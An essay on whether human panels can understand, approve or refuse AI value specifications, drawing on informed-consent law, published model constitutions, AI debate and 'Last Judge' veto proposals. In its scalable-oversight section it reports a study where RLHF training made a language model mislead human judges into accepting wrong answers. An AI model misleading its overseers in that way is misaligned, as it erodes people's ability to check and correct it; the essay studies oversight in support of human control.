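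The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think we should expect such results. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that laws requiring companies and doctors to disclose information rarely achieve their purpose. Lawmakers have to pick the right facts, somebody has to explain them well, and the recipient has to read, understand and use them. Any of these steps can fail. Each new disclosure also competes for attention with the others a person receives. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler wording can solve this, because a mortgage or a cancer treatment is complicated however one describes it. They think people facing hard decisions often want advice more than data.

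Emanuel's experiment suggests this is too pessimistic about wording, although his readers had agreed to look at a single form, and a timer on each page encouraged them to read it. A panel would be in a similar position, with one draft, perhaps months to study it, and no other duties. Competition between disclosures would therefore hardly affect it, but the complexity would remain.

Courts enforce most online agreements anyway. A company needs to know which terms apply to a sale, and it can see that a customer clicked "I agree" but not what she read. If customers could escape terms by not reading them, they would have a reason not to read, and a company could hardly sell software to a million people on the same terms. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn offered a more principled defense in 1960. He thought that someone who signs a standard form specifically agrees to the few terms the parties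 discussed and to the general type of transaction, and gives only "blanket assent" to the remaining terms, provided they are not unreasonable or indecent.

Accepting online terms without reading them is usually harmless because a judge can later read them, recognise an outrageous term and refuse to enforce it. For example, no court would enforce a term that required a user to hand over a baby to a social network.

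Llewellyn's account does not help much with clause C. Blanket assent covers minor terms that surround a deal the customer understands, but clause C is part of the deal itself. A judge would also have to decide whether the value was unreasonable or indecent, and would know no more about it than the reviewers did.

Bakos and his colleagues tested another defense, that a few careful readers might protect everyone else by taking their business elsewhere. They found too few readers for this to be plausible in the market they studied. The defense is more plausible for clause B, because a published rule for running a whole country's public administration would attract far more attention than a software licence.

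### A legal duty to be understood

American courts generally ask what the doctor disclosed. In *Reforming Informed Consent to Include Comprehension*, the legal scholar Koch (2024) proposes that they also ask what the patient understood. She describes two ways to do this: a court could ask whether the patient understood the risks, benefits and alternatives, or whether the doctor made sure the patient understood them. Koch sees advantages in the first, because courts are less likely to confuse it with the existing duty to disclose and would have one less thing to decide.

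Koch expects the proposed rule to give doctors a reason to ask patients to repeat an explanation in their own words, or to describe the best and worst ways an operation might turn out. At present, fear of liability encourages doctors to disclose too much, which can leave patients more confused. She also argues that the current rule is hardest on people with little education and on groups with good reason to distrust doctors. If a patient refuses treatment, a doctor who has checked the patient's understanding can be more confident that the refusal reflects the patient's values.

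Dougherty, writing about understanding in general, objects that if courts made comprehension a strict condition, doctors might turn away patients who struggled with the explanation, and researchers might exclude them from trials. Tam and colleagues found that less educated participants were less likely to understand randomization and placebos, and that critically ill participants were less likely to understand a study's nature or benefits. The rule could therefore shut out some of the people Koch most wants to help. Emanuel's 14-page form succeeded overall but did not improve understanding among less educated or minority participants.

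Koch admits that comprehension is hard to measure reliably, and the review by Faisal and colleagues suggests the difficulty is serious. A court would have to judge, perhaps years later, what a patient had understood before an operation. Her preferred version could also make a doctor liable even after a faultless explanation. The second version seems fairer to doctors, and it would still reward them for checking what patients understand.

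Neither version would let a proposer rely on the panel's approval of clause C, because the reviewers would not understand the clause and the proposer could not make sure that they did. The objection about shutting people out is also weaker here, because a country that leaves clause C out of the draft loses something nobody has ever missed, while a patient who fails a comprehension test may lose an operation she needs.

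### Facts that somebody knows

A proposer might argue that the panel is no worse off than an ordinary patient. Hospitals accept consent from people who can't explain randomization, so demanding more of reviewers may seem unfair.

When patients don't understand something, other people usually do and could explain it to them. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe an Italian study in which neurology patients could consult the consent form while they answered questions about it. About 97 percent of those who found the relevant passage were right about the benefits, compared with about 35 percent of those who didn't. The researchers who run a trial and the ethics committee that approves it understand randomization, so any of them can notice and correct a patient's mistake about it.

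Much of what reviewers might miss in clause B can be explained to them. They may not notice that the combined weight of future people keeps growing, but anyone who has done the calculation can show them, preferably with a table of dates and totals. The organisers could then ask each reviewer whether people born over the next nine centuries would together count for more or less than everyone now alive, and explain it again to those who get it wrong. The trials of better consent forms give some reason to expect this to work, though not for every reviewer. They are less relevant to the thousands of forecasts behind the clause, which perhaps only the proposer can understand.

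For clause C, the same methods could teach reviewers what is in the gloss, that it is wrong in some important cases, and that nobody can tell them which. A panel might answer every question about these points correctly. Its members would then know roughly what they were giving up by leaving the choice to the proposer, which matters if they are to delegate knowingly. They would still not know what the system would protect, and no doctor, judge or committee member could correct them.

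## Whether AI help lets reviewers judge values beyond their unaided understanding

If no doctor, judge or committee member can correct the reviewers' mistakes about clause C, another AI system might. It could search the draft for faults or argue against the proposer in front of the panel. How much help reviewers need depends partly on how hard a value specification is to read, and AI companies have already written several.

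### The documents that companies have written

Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that it is over 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text that language models process). That is perhaps 26,000 words, which would take a little under two hours to read.

According to the acknowledgements in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Amanda Askell wrote most of the text and Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of many sections. Several Claude models commented on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text, so AI systems already help propose the values their successors will act on. At least sixteen outsiders, including a bishop and a priest, gave detailed comments. The acknowledgements mention no vote and no outside body whose approval the company needed.

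Askell and colleagues discuss Claude's own endorsement of its values at length. They think values that are merely imposed are likely to be brittle, and they hope Claude will endorse its core values after careful reflection. They ask current models for feedback and want more formal ways to get it. But they want Claude not to undermine human oversight even if it rejects their reasons, so that safety doesn't depend on its endorsement. A model trained on the constitution may approve of it because of that training, so its disagreement would be more informative than its approval.

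Human reviewers would find Claude's constitution difficult to assess. Askell and colleagues wrote it mainly for Claude, and put precision ahead of accessibility. They generally prefer cultivating good judgment to setting rules, and accept that this makes a model's behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. A reviewer could understand every sentence and still not know what Claude would do in a hard case. Askell and colleagues also warn that training is imperfect, so a model may not behave as the constitution describes.

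OpenAI has substantially revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, since the first version in 2024. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as partly a public reference point that people can criticise and help improve. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes one attempt to involve the public. About a thousand people in 19 countries took part, but they did not read the Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of five to twenty prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 percent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, guessing would have produced 50 percent agreement.

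Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. It did not check the final proposals with the participants, and acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. The 80 percent measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec on examples that OpenAI had selected, so it does not mean that four in five participants would approve the Spec. Participants also judged each example in isolation, so someone could rank answers to a request for erotica, for instance, without considering children's safety.

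Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company intends it to guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview reported in Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A reviewer can understand that order of priority, but it becomes less clear when someone has to decide what counts as working around a rule.

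### Whether readers agree on what a document requires

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for hard cases. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI systems write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. One request came from a user about to address a board of directors, who wanted a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud would halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. An AI system then graded how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 for strong opposition to 6 for strong support.

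Over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced wide disagreement across most of the models. Companies give their models different guidelines, so some of this disagreement is not evidence about any one document. The five OpenAI models provide a better test because OpenAI trained all of them to follow the Model Spec.

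Zhang and colleagues gave the whole Spec to three AI evaluators from different companies and asked whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. A majority of the evaluators judged that all five answers broke the rules in 1.1 percent of randomly sampled scenarios and in 5.1 percent of scenarios that strongly divided the models. If five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may be at fault. In some of these cases, the researchers found a direct conflict between principles. For example, refusing a request with possible research uses would fail to assume good intentions, but complying might help someone do harm.

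The evaluators also disagreed with one another. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5 percent and o3 with 35.5 percent. Each pair agreed on between 68 and 77 percent of answers, with an average of about 72 percent. If each evaluator had found fault at random with 40 percent of answers, the average rate here, pairs would still have agreed on 52 percent (0.4² + 0.6²). Agreement therefore exceeded chance by about 20 percentage points out of a possible 48, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

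One of their disagreements bears on clause A. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college, and a model wrote one. The evaluator o3 accepted it because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. A panel that had voted unanimously to forbid deception could split the same way over whether an omission deceives anyone, so reviewers may understand even clause A less well than they think.

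These figures don't show how often people would disagree about ordinary requests, because the evaluators were AI systems and the scenarios were deliberately difficult. Several of the researchers also worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, although OpenAI's was the only detailed public specification they could find at the time. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI tested whether people who had read the Spec could predict what it required.

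But the same method could help a panel. An AI system could write thousands of awkward cases under clause A and pick out a few dozen on which other systems disagreed. The reviewers could argue about those and ask the proposer to reword the clause. They shouldn't assume that the remaining cases were fine, since the systems could agree on a wrong answer. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, and Zhang and colleagues think the refusal conflicted with the Spec's principle that no topic is off limits. With clause C, the systems might all agree only because they had all applied the gloss, even in cases where it is wrong.

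### How a weaker judge can use a stronger critic

An AI critic is most useful when a fault is hard to find but easy to check. Reviewers could easily miss that Clause B may let the system reverse its plans merely because time has passed. The clause weighs a person born *t* years "from now" at 1/(1 + *t*/100), and "now" could mean the day of each decision. Suppose the system can help either 10 people who will be born in a hundred years or 16 who will be born in two hundred. Today the ten weigh 10 × 1/2 = 5 and the sixteen weigh 16 × 1/3 ≈ 5.3, so the system plans to help the sixteen. A century later, the ten are newborn and weigh 10, while the sixteen are still a century from birth and weigh 8. On this reading of "now", the system would abandon a plan it had followed for a hundred years, even if every forecast had come true.

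If "now" means the day of ratification instead, the system keeps to its plan. But then a woman born a century after the vote counts, throughout her life, for half as much as someone who was alive that day. A critic could show the panel both problems in a few minutes, and the reviewers could check them with a calculator, so they wouldn't have to trust the critic.

Many claims about a draft of AI values are hard to check. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, because an opponent could point the judge to the weakest part of a false argument.

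Suppose the proposer predicts that clause B will close forty hospitals, and its opponent predicts a hundred. The opponent attacks the proposer's forecast of tax revenue, then the revenue figure for one region, then the assumption that a factory there will stay open. The reviewers can check the assumption about the factory. They never examine most of the other forecasts, but they know that a capable opponent had a reason to attack those too and chose this assumption instead.

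Debate between AI systems fails if the opponent can't find the weak step in an argument. An argument might have a thousand steps, one of them wrong, with neither system knowing which. A panel that checked ten steps at random would have a 1 percent chance of finding the mistake. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their version, one system breaks a question into smaller claims and the other estimates how probable each claim is. They proved that an honest system can win without vastly more computation than a dishonest one, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates.

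The long-range forecasts behind clause B may not meet that condition. An economy that grows by 1.2 percent a year for two centuries ends up about 50 percent larger than if it had grown by 1 percent, and that difference could easily change which sea walls are worth building.

### What judges gained, and how they went wrong

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer two-choice questions about stories they had not read. AI debaters that had the story each argued for one answer and could quote passages from it. People chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. AI judges weaker than the debaters were right 76 percent of the time after a debate and 48 percent without one.

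The judges in that experiment lacked information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested AI judges that had the same information as the debaters but were less capable. Debate clearly helped judges that were missing a text, but the results were mixed when judges had the same information as the debaters. This is discouraging for the panel, which could have every page of the draft and still not understand clause C.

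Help from a single AI system can make people worse at judging answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a language model with a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve of. They then gave people a few minutes to judge the model's answers to reading questions and its computer programs. The training had made the model more convincing but not more accurate, and people accepted its wrong answers more often than before the training.

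Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. The most likely explanation is that Khan's debaters had opponents, unlike Wen's model. All these experiments used models much weaker than current ones, so their percentages are a poor guide to how well a panel would do now. But the contrast is a good reason to have another system explain the proposer's draft as well.

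### From questions with answers to questions of value

Khan and Wen could tell when their judges were wrong because they had the correct answers. Some disputes about a value specification can also be checked against a correct answer, such as whether clause B allows the system to reverse its plans. But two debaters might agree on every hospital that clause B would close and still disagree about whether a person born a century from now should count half as much as someone alive today. The panel couldn't settle that by looking anything up, and might prefer the more eloquent side.

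A defender of debate could reply that the panel doesn't need an external answer. If the specification is meant to express the reviewers' own values, a debate succeeds when it leads them to the choice they would have made after much longer thought. Organisers could test this by having some reviewers discuss the weighting for six months without AI help, then comparing their conclusions with those of people who watched an afternoon of debate. This seems a fair test for clause B, because ordinary people can understand the question and have views on it.

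It is less useful for clause C. Khan's judges could have read the missing story, and they understood the sentences that debaters quoted from it. No quotation from clause C would help the panel in that way.

A rival system could still test the proposer's claim that nobody can describe the cases where the gloss is wrong. If it described one to the reviewers in plain language, and the proposer had to concede that the description was accurate, the reviewers would learn something about the clause. They would also learn that the proposer was less capable or less candid than they had thought. If the rival failed, the value might really be impossible to describe, or the two systems might share a limitation.

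### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Mathematicians can accept an AI system's results without understanding how the system reached them. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026. The model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a fairly small program can check every step.

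A topologist who can't follow an AI system's proof can still accept the theorem. She reads the statement, confirms that words such as "smooth" and "sphere" have their usual definitions, and runs a proof checker. The system's motives don't matter, because a checker that works properly would reject a false step even from a dishonest system. Most people can't understand the statement, but many mathematicians can, and they had been asking the question for decades before an AI system answered it.

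To accept a draft in this way, a panel would need a statement it could read and a checker it could trust. Clause A provides a readable statement, but no program can reliably decide whether an answer deceives someone. AI evaluators are the nearest equivalent, and those in Zhang's experiment disagreed about more than a quarter of the answers.

Clause B is better suited to proof because it contains an exact formula. Lean could confirm that the combined weight of future people grows without limit if births hold steady, and engineers might be able to prove that the system's code uses the formula. Neither proof would show that someone born a century from now should count for a half, so the reviewers would still have to decide whether they want the rule.

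With clause C, the proposer might write the value in a formal language and prove that the system will act on it. The proof would be like a Lean proof of a theorem whose statement nobody can read.

A better candidate for the theorem is an explicit limit on the system, such as "whatever clause C recommends, the system will never order anyone's detention". Engineers might be able to prove that the system never issues a detention command. But it could still put more people in prison indirectly, for instance by cutting funding for defence lawyers, and it would be very hard to define every such route in advance. The proof would cover only the routes included in the definition, whereas the panel presumably cares about anyone who ends up in prison because of the system.

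The theorem could instead be that the proposer correctly followed the method that produced the values, so the panel wouldn't have to take the proposer's word for it. If the method was coherent extrapolated volition, somebody would first have to define "thought better" exactly, and people might disagree about that definition as much as they do about values.

### How to test assisted reviewers

To test whether AI help lets reviewers tell good drafts from bad ones, experimenters need drafts that some people can judge but the reviewers can't judge unaided. Rules for allocating donor kidneys might work. Specialists could write some rules they consider sound and alter others in ways they would find unacceptable, for example by changing a points formula so that it almost excludes patients with a rare tissue type. The reviewers would be members of the public.

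Some reviewers would read only the rules, some would hear only from a proposer, and the rest would watch the proposer debate an opponent. The proposer should try equally hard to get good and bad rules approved, and should choose the most appealing of many versions, as a capable system might in practice. The most important result would be how often each group approved the bad rules, since that largely determines how strong a vote is as evidence. The organisers would also need to check that the debate hadn't simply made people reject everything. If a debate reduced approval of bad rules from 40 percent to 20 percent, about eighty independent judgments of bad rules in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

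They could then repeat the experiment with stronger proposers and with reviewers who knew less. If reviewers who watched debates still rejected most of the bad rules, that would be some reason to rely on a similar procedure for clause B. If they approved more bad rules with each repetition, a panel would probably do even worse on a draft that no human specialist could judge.

Clause C needs a different test. Engineers could run a simulated town according to a long formula with no short description in English, and write a second formula that fits the same gloss but leads to different decisions in some cases. Reviewers would watch the town and then hear two AI systems argue over which formula governs it. The engineers would know the answer. If the reviewers did no better than chance, they would be in the position the strict view describes, where the proposer makes the choice for them. If they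 did much better, they could at least tell the two values apart, though they would still have to decide which they wanted.

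## Whether refusing or withdrawing needs less understanding than approving

Reviewers who understand too little of clause C to approve it might still understand enough to reject it. In medicine, doctors usually can't operate on a patient who refuses, even if the refusal is uninformed, whereas uninformed consent may not be enough to permit the operation.

### A patient's mistaken refusal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a competent man who refuses safe, urgent surgery because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. Without the surgery he will have a moderate disability, and there is no time to correct his misunderstanding. Doctors still may not strap him to the bed and operate.

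This is awkward for anyone who thinks consent exists to protect autonomous decisions, since the man's refusal is no more autonomous than an equally confused agreement would be. In similar cases, some philosophers accept that forced treatment can be legitimate, while others conclude that the rule against it is justified by something besides autonomy. David Enoch avoids the problem by taking autonomy to mean that some matters are a person's own to decide, even in ignorance.

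A patient's "yes" gives the surgeon a right she didn't have before, so it has to meet certain conditions, while a "no" gives her no new right. If confusion invalidates his "yes", she doesn't have permission to operate, and if it invalidates his "no", she usually still doesn't.

Doctors may treat people who can't make a valid decision, such as unconscious patients, so a refusal can fail too, as it did in the English Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992). Miss T, who was about twenty and 34 weeks pregnant, went into hospital with chest pains after a road accident. Her mother was a Jehovah's Witness, but Miss T had never joined the faith. After some time alone with her mother, she told a nurse, unprompted, that she did not want a blood transfusion. Nobody thought she needed one. She refused again that night, before a Caesarean section. A doctor told her that the hospital could use other fluids, though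 they carried oxygen less well, and that transfusions were not often necessary after a Caesarean. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had read or explained to her. Her baby was stillborn, and her own condition became critical.

The trial judge called the form a refusal "in form only and not in reality", but accepted her spoken refusals as valid when she made them. On appeal, Lord Donaldson affirmed that an adult may refuse treatment for reasons that are irrational, unknown or non-existent. The court still upheld the ruling that doctors could lawfully give her blood, because her refusal had not covered the emergency. According to The Independent's law report of the case, *Decision on treatment did not cover emergency*, doctors should check whether shock, pain or drugs have affected a refusing patient's capacity, whether someone else has overridden her will, and whether she meant her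 decision to apply to what has since happened.

A refusal doesn't need good reasons, but it has to be a refusal of the thing in question. If a panel rejected clause C because it thought the clause was an unnecessary refinement, and the clause was actually the only way to end a famine, it isn't clear that the panel refused the only way to end a famine.

Refusing wisely, however, takes the same information as consenting wisely. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, points out that for either answer a patient needs to know what will happen with the surgery and without it. Douglas (2022), in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*, argues for a stricter test of competence when patients refuse, because doctors mostly offer treatments that are good for the patient. Acting on incompetent consent therefore tends to do no harm, while acting on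 an incompetent refusal tends to lose the patient a benefit. Lawlor (2016), in *Cake or Death*, defends a similar asymmetry with a comedy routine in which an inquisitor offers people cake or death. The question is easy, but it would be sensible to demand more competence of someone who picks death.

Pugh objects that Douglas overlooks the wrong of overriding a competent refusal. He would hold both answers to the same standard and look for better evidence that it has been met when the stakes are high. That seems the better rule for a panel, because either answer could do serious harm. Douglas's argument also depends on the reliability of whoever makes the offer. If a proposer were known to submit mostly good drafts, an uninformed refusal would usually be a mistake. Nobody knows how reliable the proposer of clause C is, so nobody knows whether approving or refusing it without understanding is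 more likely to be a mistake.

### Warnings from a wiser self

Yudkowsky (2004), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives another reason to treat approval and refusal unequally. He proposes that an AI act on the wishes people would have in common if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B.

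Fred would readily agree if someone explained this to him, so it is what Yudkowsky calls a short-distance extrapolation. A person would accept a medium-distance one only after long education and argument. In a long-distance extrapolation, a person's improved self wants something that his present self finds "blankly incomprehensible". If the proposer had reached clause C by extrapolation, it would be a long-distance result.

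Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably is a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

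Refusing and approving differ partly in how much they rule out. If a country has a hundred possible futures, a warning against one leaves ninety-nine, while an instruction to bring one about rules out all the others. Yudkowsky therefore required less agreement for avoiding a narrow range of futures than for steering into one.

A panel could rewrite clause C on this model, so that the value could only rule out actions. The system could then leave a forest standing for reasons nobody understood, but it could not reorganise the schools for those reasons. The draft would have to limit the number of prohibitions, because a system that vetoed every plan but one would in effect choose that plan.

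Yudkowsky was not firmly committed to the rule. Later in the paper, he moved it out of the AI's essential starting design, partly because rules that demand a lot of agreement can make it too hard to agree on better rules. He also said he could imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but added, "I would want there to be a comprehensible reason." For clause C, that reason might be the method's record on questions people can check, which reviewers could understand without understanding the value.

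### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would inspect the predicted outcome before the AI acted and return a single bit, 1 or 0. He thought a sound theory of AI safety might require such a judge.

A Last Judge wouldn't need to understand the AI's values to reject some of their results. Fred comes from an imaginary people who have never heard of AI, and he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is. Yudkowsky is still confident that Fred would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips. A judge who saw a future with no people in it would know enough to return a 0.

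Most futures would be harder to judge. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he expects most of them would still recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He thinks even a good future is guaranteed to contain something that would horrify us too, so he doubts that the past should have a veto over the future.

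The example is good evidence that horror is an unreliable reason to refuse, but weaker evidence against vetoes in general, because the inhabitants of a bad future might also approve of it by their own standards. Enslaved people already objected to slavery in 1800, so the case against it doesn't rest on the standards of 2000. If an enslaved person had been the Last Judge, the result might have been quite different.

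Thomas Cederborg raises other problems in *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI*. He is mainly concerned with an extrapolated judge, where a procedure works out what a wiser version of some person, Steve, would think, and that version controls the off switch. An ordinary human judge may understand too little to object to a bad plan, but an extrapolated judge may fail to protect Steve even if it understands everything.

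Suppose the designers have misunderstood what a human mind is, so the procedure extrapolates something slightly different from Steve. The resulting mind knows that it didn't come from a human. It feels uncomfortable interfering with anything humans have started, so it lets a terrible plan go ahead. Steve doesn't object either, because he wouldn't have been working on the plan if he had seen what was wrong with it.

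Cederborg thinks that accepting only a judge who approves of the procedure that produced him, as a safeguard, could make matters worse by favouring a mind like Dave, who approves of a procedure only if it produces Dave. Every reasonable extrapolation of Steve might reject a procedure that favours such minds. The safeguard would then exclude all those extrapolations and leave Dave to represent Steve.

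Neither problem affects an ordinary human judge. Cederborg objects to relying on ordinary people, arguing that probably no human understands extrapolation well enough for their approval of a particular procedure to mean much. That seems right about a judge's approval, but her refusal could still prevent the future without people.

His practical objections, that reckless people might remove the veto and that sensible people might stop believing it, apply to both kinds of judge. Suppose a team thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its judge is faulty and rejects everything, and that a sound judge would reject 60 percent of drafts. After five rejections in a row, the team should be about 40 percent sure that the judge is faulty, and after ten, about 90 percent. If a rival were about to launch something worse, overruling the judge could seem reasonable. But the team may have been wrong about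 the 60 percent, because a sound judge would reject all ten drafts if all ten were bad.

Cederborg does not reject the idea of a Last Judge. He compares it to a seat belt, which can be dangerous to a driver who thinks it gives complete protection.

The history of coherent extrapolated volition offers some support for a veto. In a later version, delegates for every person negotiate over what the AI will do, on the assumption that a lottery will settle their votes. This gives an advantage to anyone who wants other people to suffer. The other delegates will make concessions to stop that person's delegate from voting for the suffering, and the worse it is, the more they will concede. According to *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, by Cederborg and Chi Nguyen, this flaw went unnoticed for many years. Someone who studied the proposal carefully in those years could easily have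 approved it by mistake. Once the flaw had been described, a reader could reject the proposal after a few sentences. Rejecting a draft may require understanding only one fault, whereas approving it requires some confidence that no serious fault remains.

### Leaving after saying yes

People in medical research may also withdraw at any point, without having to understand the study better than they did when they joined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this right protects them from domination, meaning someone else's arbitrary control. A volunteer who freely joined a study would still be in the researchers' power if she could never leave. This explanation is incomplete, because most people think patients should decide even where close supervision already prevents doctors from abusing their power.

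Withdrawal can't undo what has already happened. A volunteer who leaves a drug trial has already swallowed some of the pills, and researchers often keep the data they have collected from her. She may also need to know how to stop safely, because someone who has been on steroids for months can become dangerously ill if she stops suddenly.

A country that had followed clause B for twenty years would be in a similar position, with hospitals closed, surgeons retired and sea walls half built. Voters could repeal the clause without understanding it, but repeal would not restore the country they had before. They would also need advice on how to wind the policy down, possibly from the system they were trying to restrain.

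Researchers sometimes have to give participants new information even if no one has asked to leave. Under American federal rules, researchers should, where appropriate, promise in the consent form to tell participants about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. If a trial drug turns out to damage the liver, a volunteer's earlier consent doesn't show that she accepts that risk.

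The panel's approval of clause B would depend on forecasts, so it might need renewing too. If births fell by half, the combined weight of the people born over the next nine centuries would be about 15 billion instead of 30 billion, and the system would favour people alive now more than the panel had expected. The draft should specify in advance which changes require a new vote, because otherwise the proposer could decide when the panel needed to know.

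### Trying clause B in one region

The panel could also approve clause B in stages. For the first year, the system would only record what it would do under the clause, while officials kept making the decisions. Reviewers who had been unable to connect 30 billion future people to any particular hospital could then see in the record which hospitals the clause would affect.

One entry might concern a coastal region of two million people that can afford either a cardiac ward or a sea wall. The ward would save 25 people a year for twenty years, or 500 people, nearly all of them already alive. The wall would save 1,500 people from a flood that the system expects in two hundred years. If those people are forty years old on average when the flood comes, they will be born about 160 years from now, and each counts for 1/(1 + 1.6), or about 0.38. Together they count for about 577, which is more than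 500, so the system would build the wall.

A reviewer who reads this entry learns something about clause B that she probably didn't learn from the formula alone. She can say whether she is pleased or appalled by it even if she can't check the flood forecast.

If the panel wanted to continue and residents agreed in a local vote, the clause could take effect in that region for five years. The proposer would publish its forecasts beforehand, and an independent office would report what happened. The clause would lapse after that period unless a new vote renewed it, so nobody could treat silence as approval.

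If the office looked only at total deaths, it might not notice the 125 that the ward would have prevented. A region of that size might have 90,000 deaths in five years, and chance alone could easily move that total by 300. The 125 would probably show among deaths from heart attacks, if there were about 3,000 of those and chance typically moved the number by about 55.

Even a good report would show more of the harms than the benefits. Residents would see people die whom the ward could have saved, but nobody alive would see the wall hold back the flood. Because many of clause B's benefits come long after its harms, experience might turn voters against it even if it was a good rule. Experience would favor a rule with quick benefits and slow harms. The trial could also understate the harms, since heart patients might travel to a ward in the next region, which they couldn't do if that ward had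 closed too.

Some faults are easier to find by argument than by experience. A five-year trial, for example, would not reveal that the clause may let the system reverse its plans just because time has passed.

The voters must also be able to reverse clause B, so the region would have to pay to preserve the site for the ward and keep enough trained staff. Otherwise the ward could not open even if they rejected the clause in the fresh vote. Five years under the clause might also change the voters in ways that lead them to approve it. The organisers could check for this by asking people elsewhere to read the same results and vote separately.

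A trial of clause C would inform a refusal better than an approval. Residents who found that the system kept separating families could vote against the clause without knowing what it protected. If they noticed nothing bad, they would have learned only that the clause had done no harm they could recognise, which might be a reason to tolerate it but is hardly a reason to want it.

### What refusal costs

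Doctors must usually respect a patient's refusal even when it is mistaken, because the decision is about his own body and he bears most of the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this rule for cases without severe danger to third parties. A panel that rejects a value specification is deciding mostly for other people, so it can't simply claim a patient's right to refuse mistakenly.

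In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg gives a reason to doubt that refusing is safer, even though it leaves things as they are. He discusses a rule that would let an AI act only in ways that make nobody worse off. In a large population, anything a powerful AI could do, including nothing, would make someone worse off, so the rule would forbid every option.

Rejecting one clause leaves many others possible, but a panel that rejects every value it can't understand is choosing a future in which present values stay roughly as they are. If Americans in 1800 had done this, enslaved people would have borne most of the harm.

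How much harm refusal does depends partly on whether people learn anything while they wait. Suppose a clause that nobody can repeal has a 90 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives a year for two hundred years and a 10 percent chance of causing 1,000 deaths a year over the same period. Adopting it now would save 160,000 lives on average, while refusing it forever would save none. If the panel could first learn for certain whether the clause was good from a harmless five-year trial, the average would rise to 175,500, because the panel would lose five years of benefits but would never adopt a bad clause. If the panel learned nothing from the trial and adopted the clause anyway, it would save 4,000 fewer lives on average than by adopting it now.

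Permanent refusal looks bad here because the clause is probably good. If the odds were even, adopting it immediately would be no better on average than refusing it, and the informative trial would save 97,500 lives. Nobody has a reliable figure for clause C, and a trial would reveal little about the value that clause protects. The best reason to refuse clause C is probably that a later panel could still approve it.

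That assumes later panels will be free to wait. Cederborg and Nguyen argue that people might rush a decision even if they had stopped every rival AI project. A coalition of governments might launch a system before an election broke up the coalition, or a shrinking majority might act while it still had the votes. If a refusal is unlikely to survive such pressure, a limited trial that people can end may be safer.

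### What would settle the question

The test with good and bad rules for allocating donor kidneys could also help answer this question, if the experimenters used equal numbers of each and varied how much they explained. They would then count how many of the rejected rules were bad and how many of the approved ones were good. If rejections stayed accurate as people understood less, while approvals became less accurate, a poorly informed "no" would be better evidence than a poorly informed "yes". If people rejected whatever they didn't understand, their refusals would be very weak evidence about the rules.

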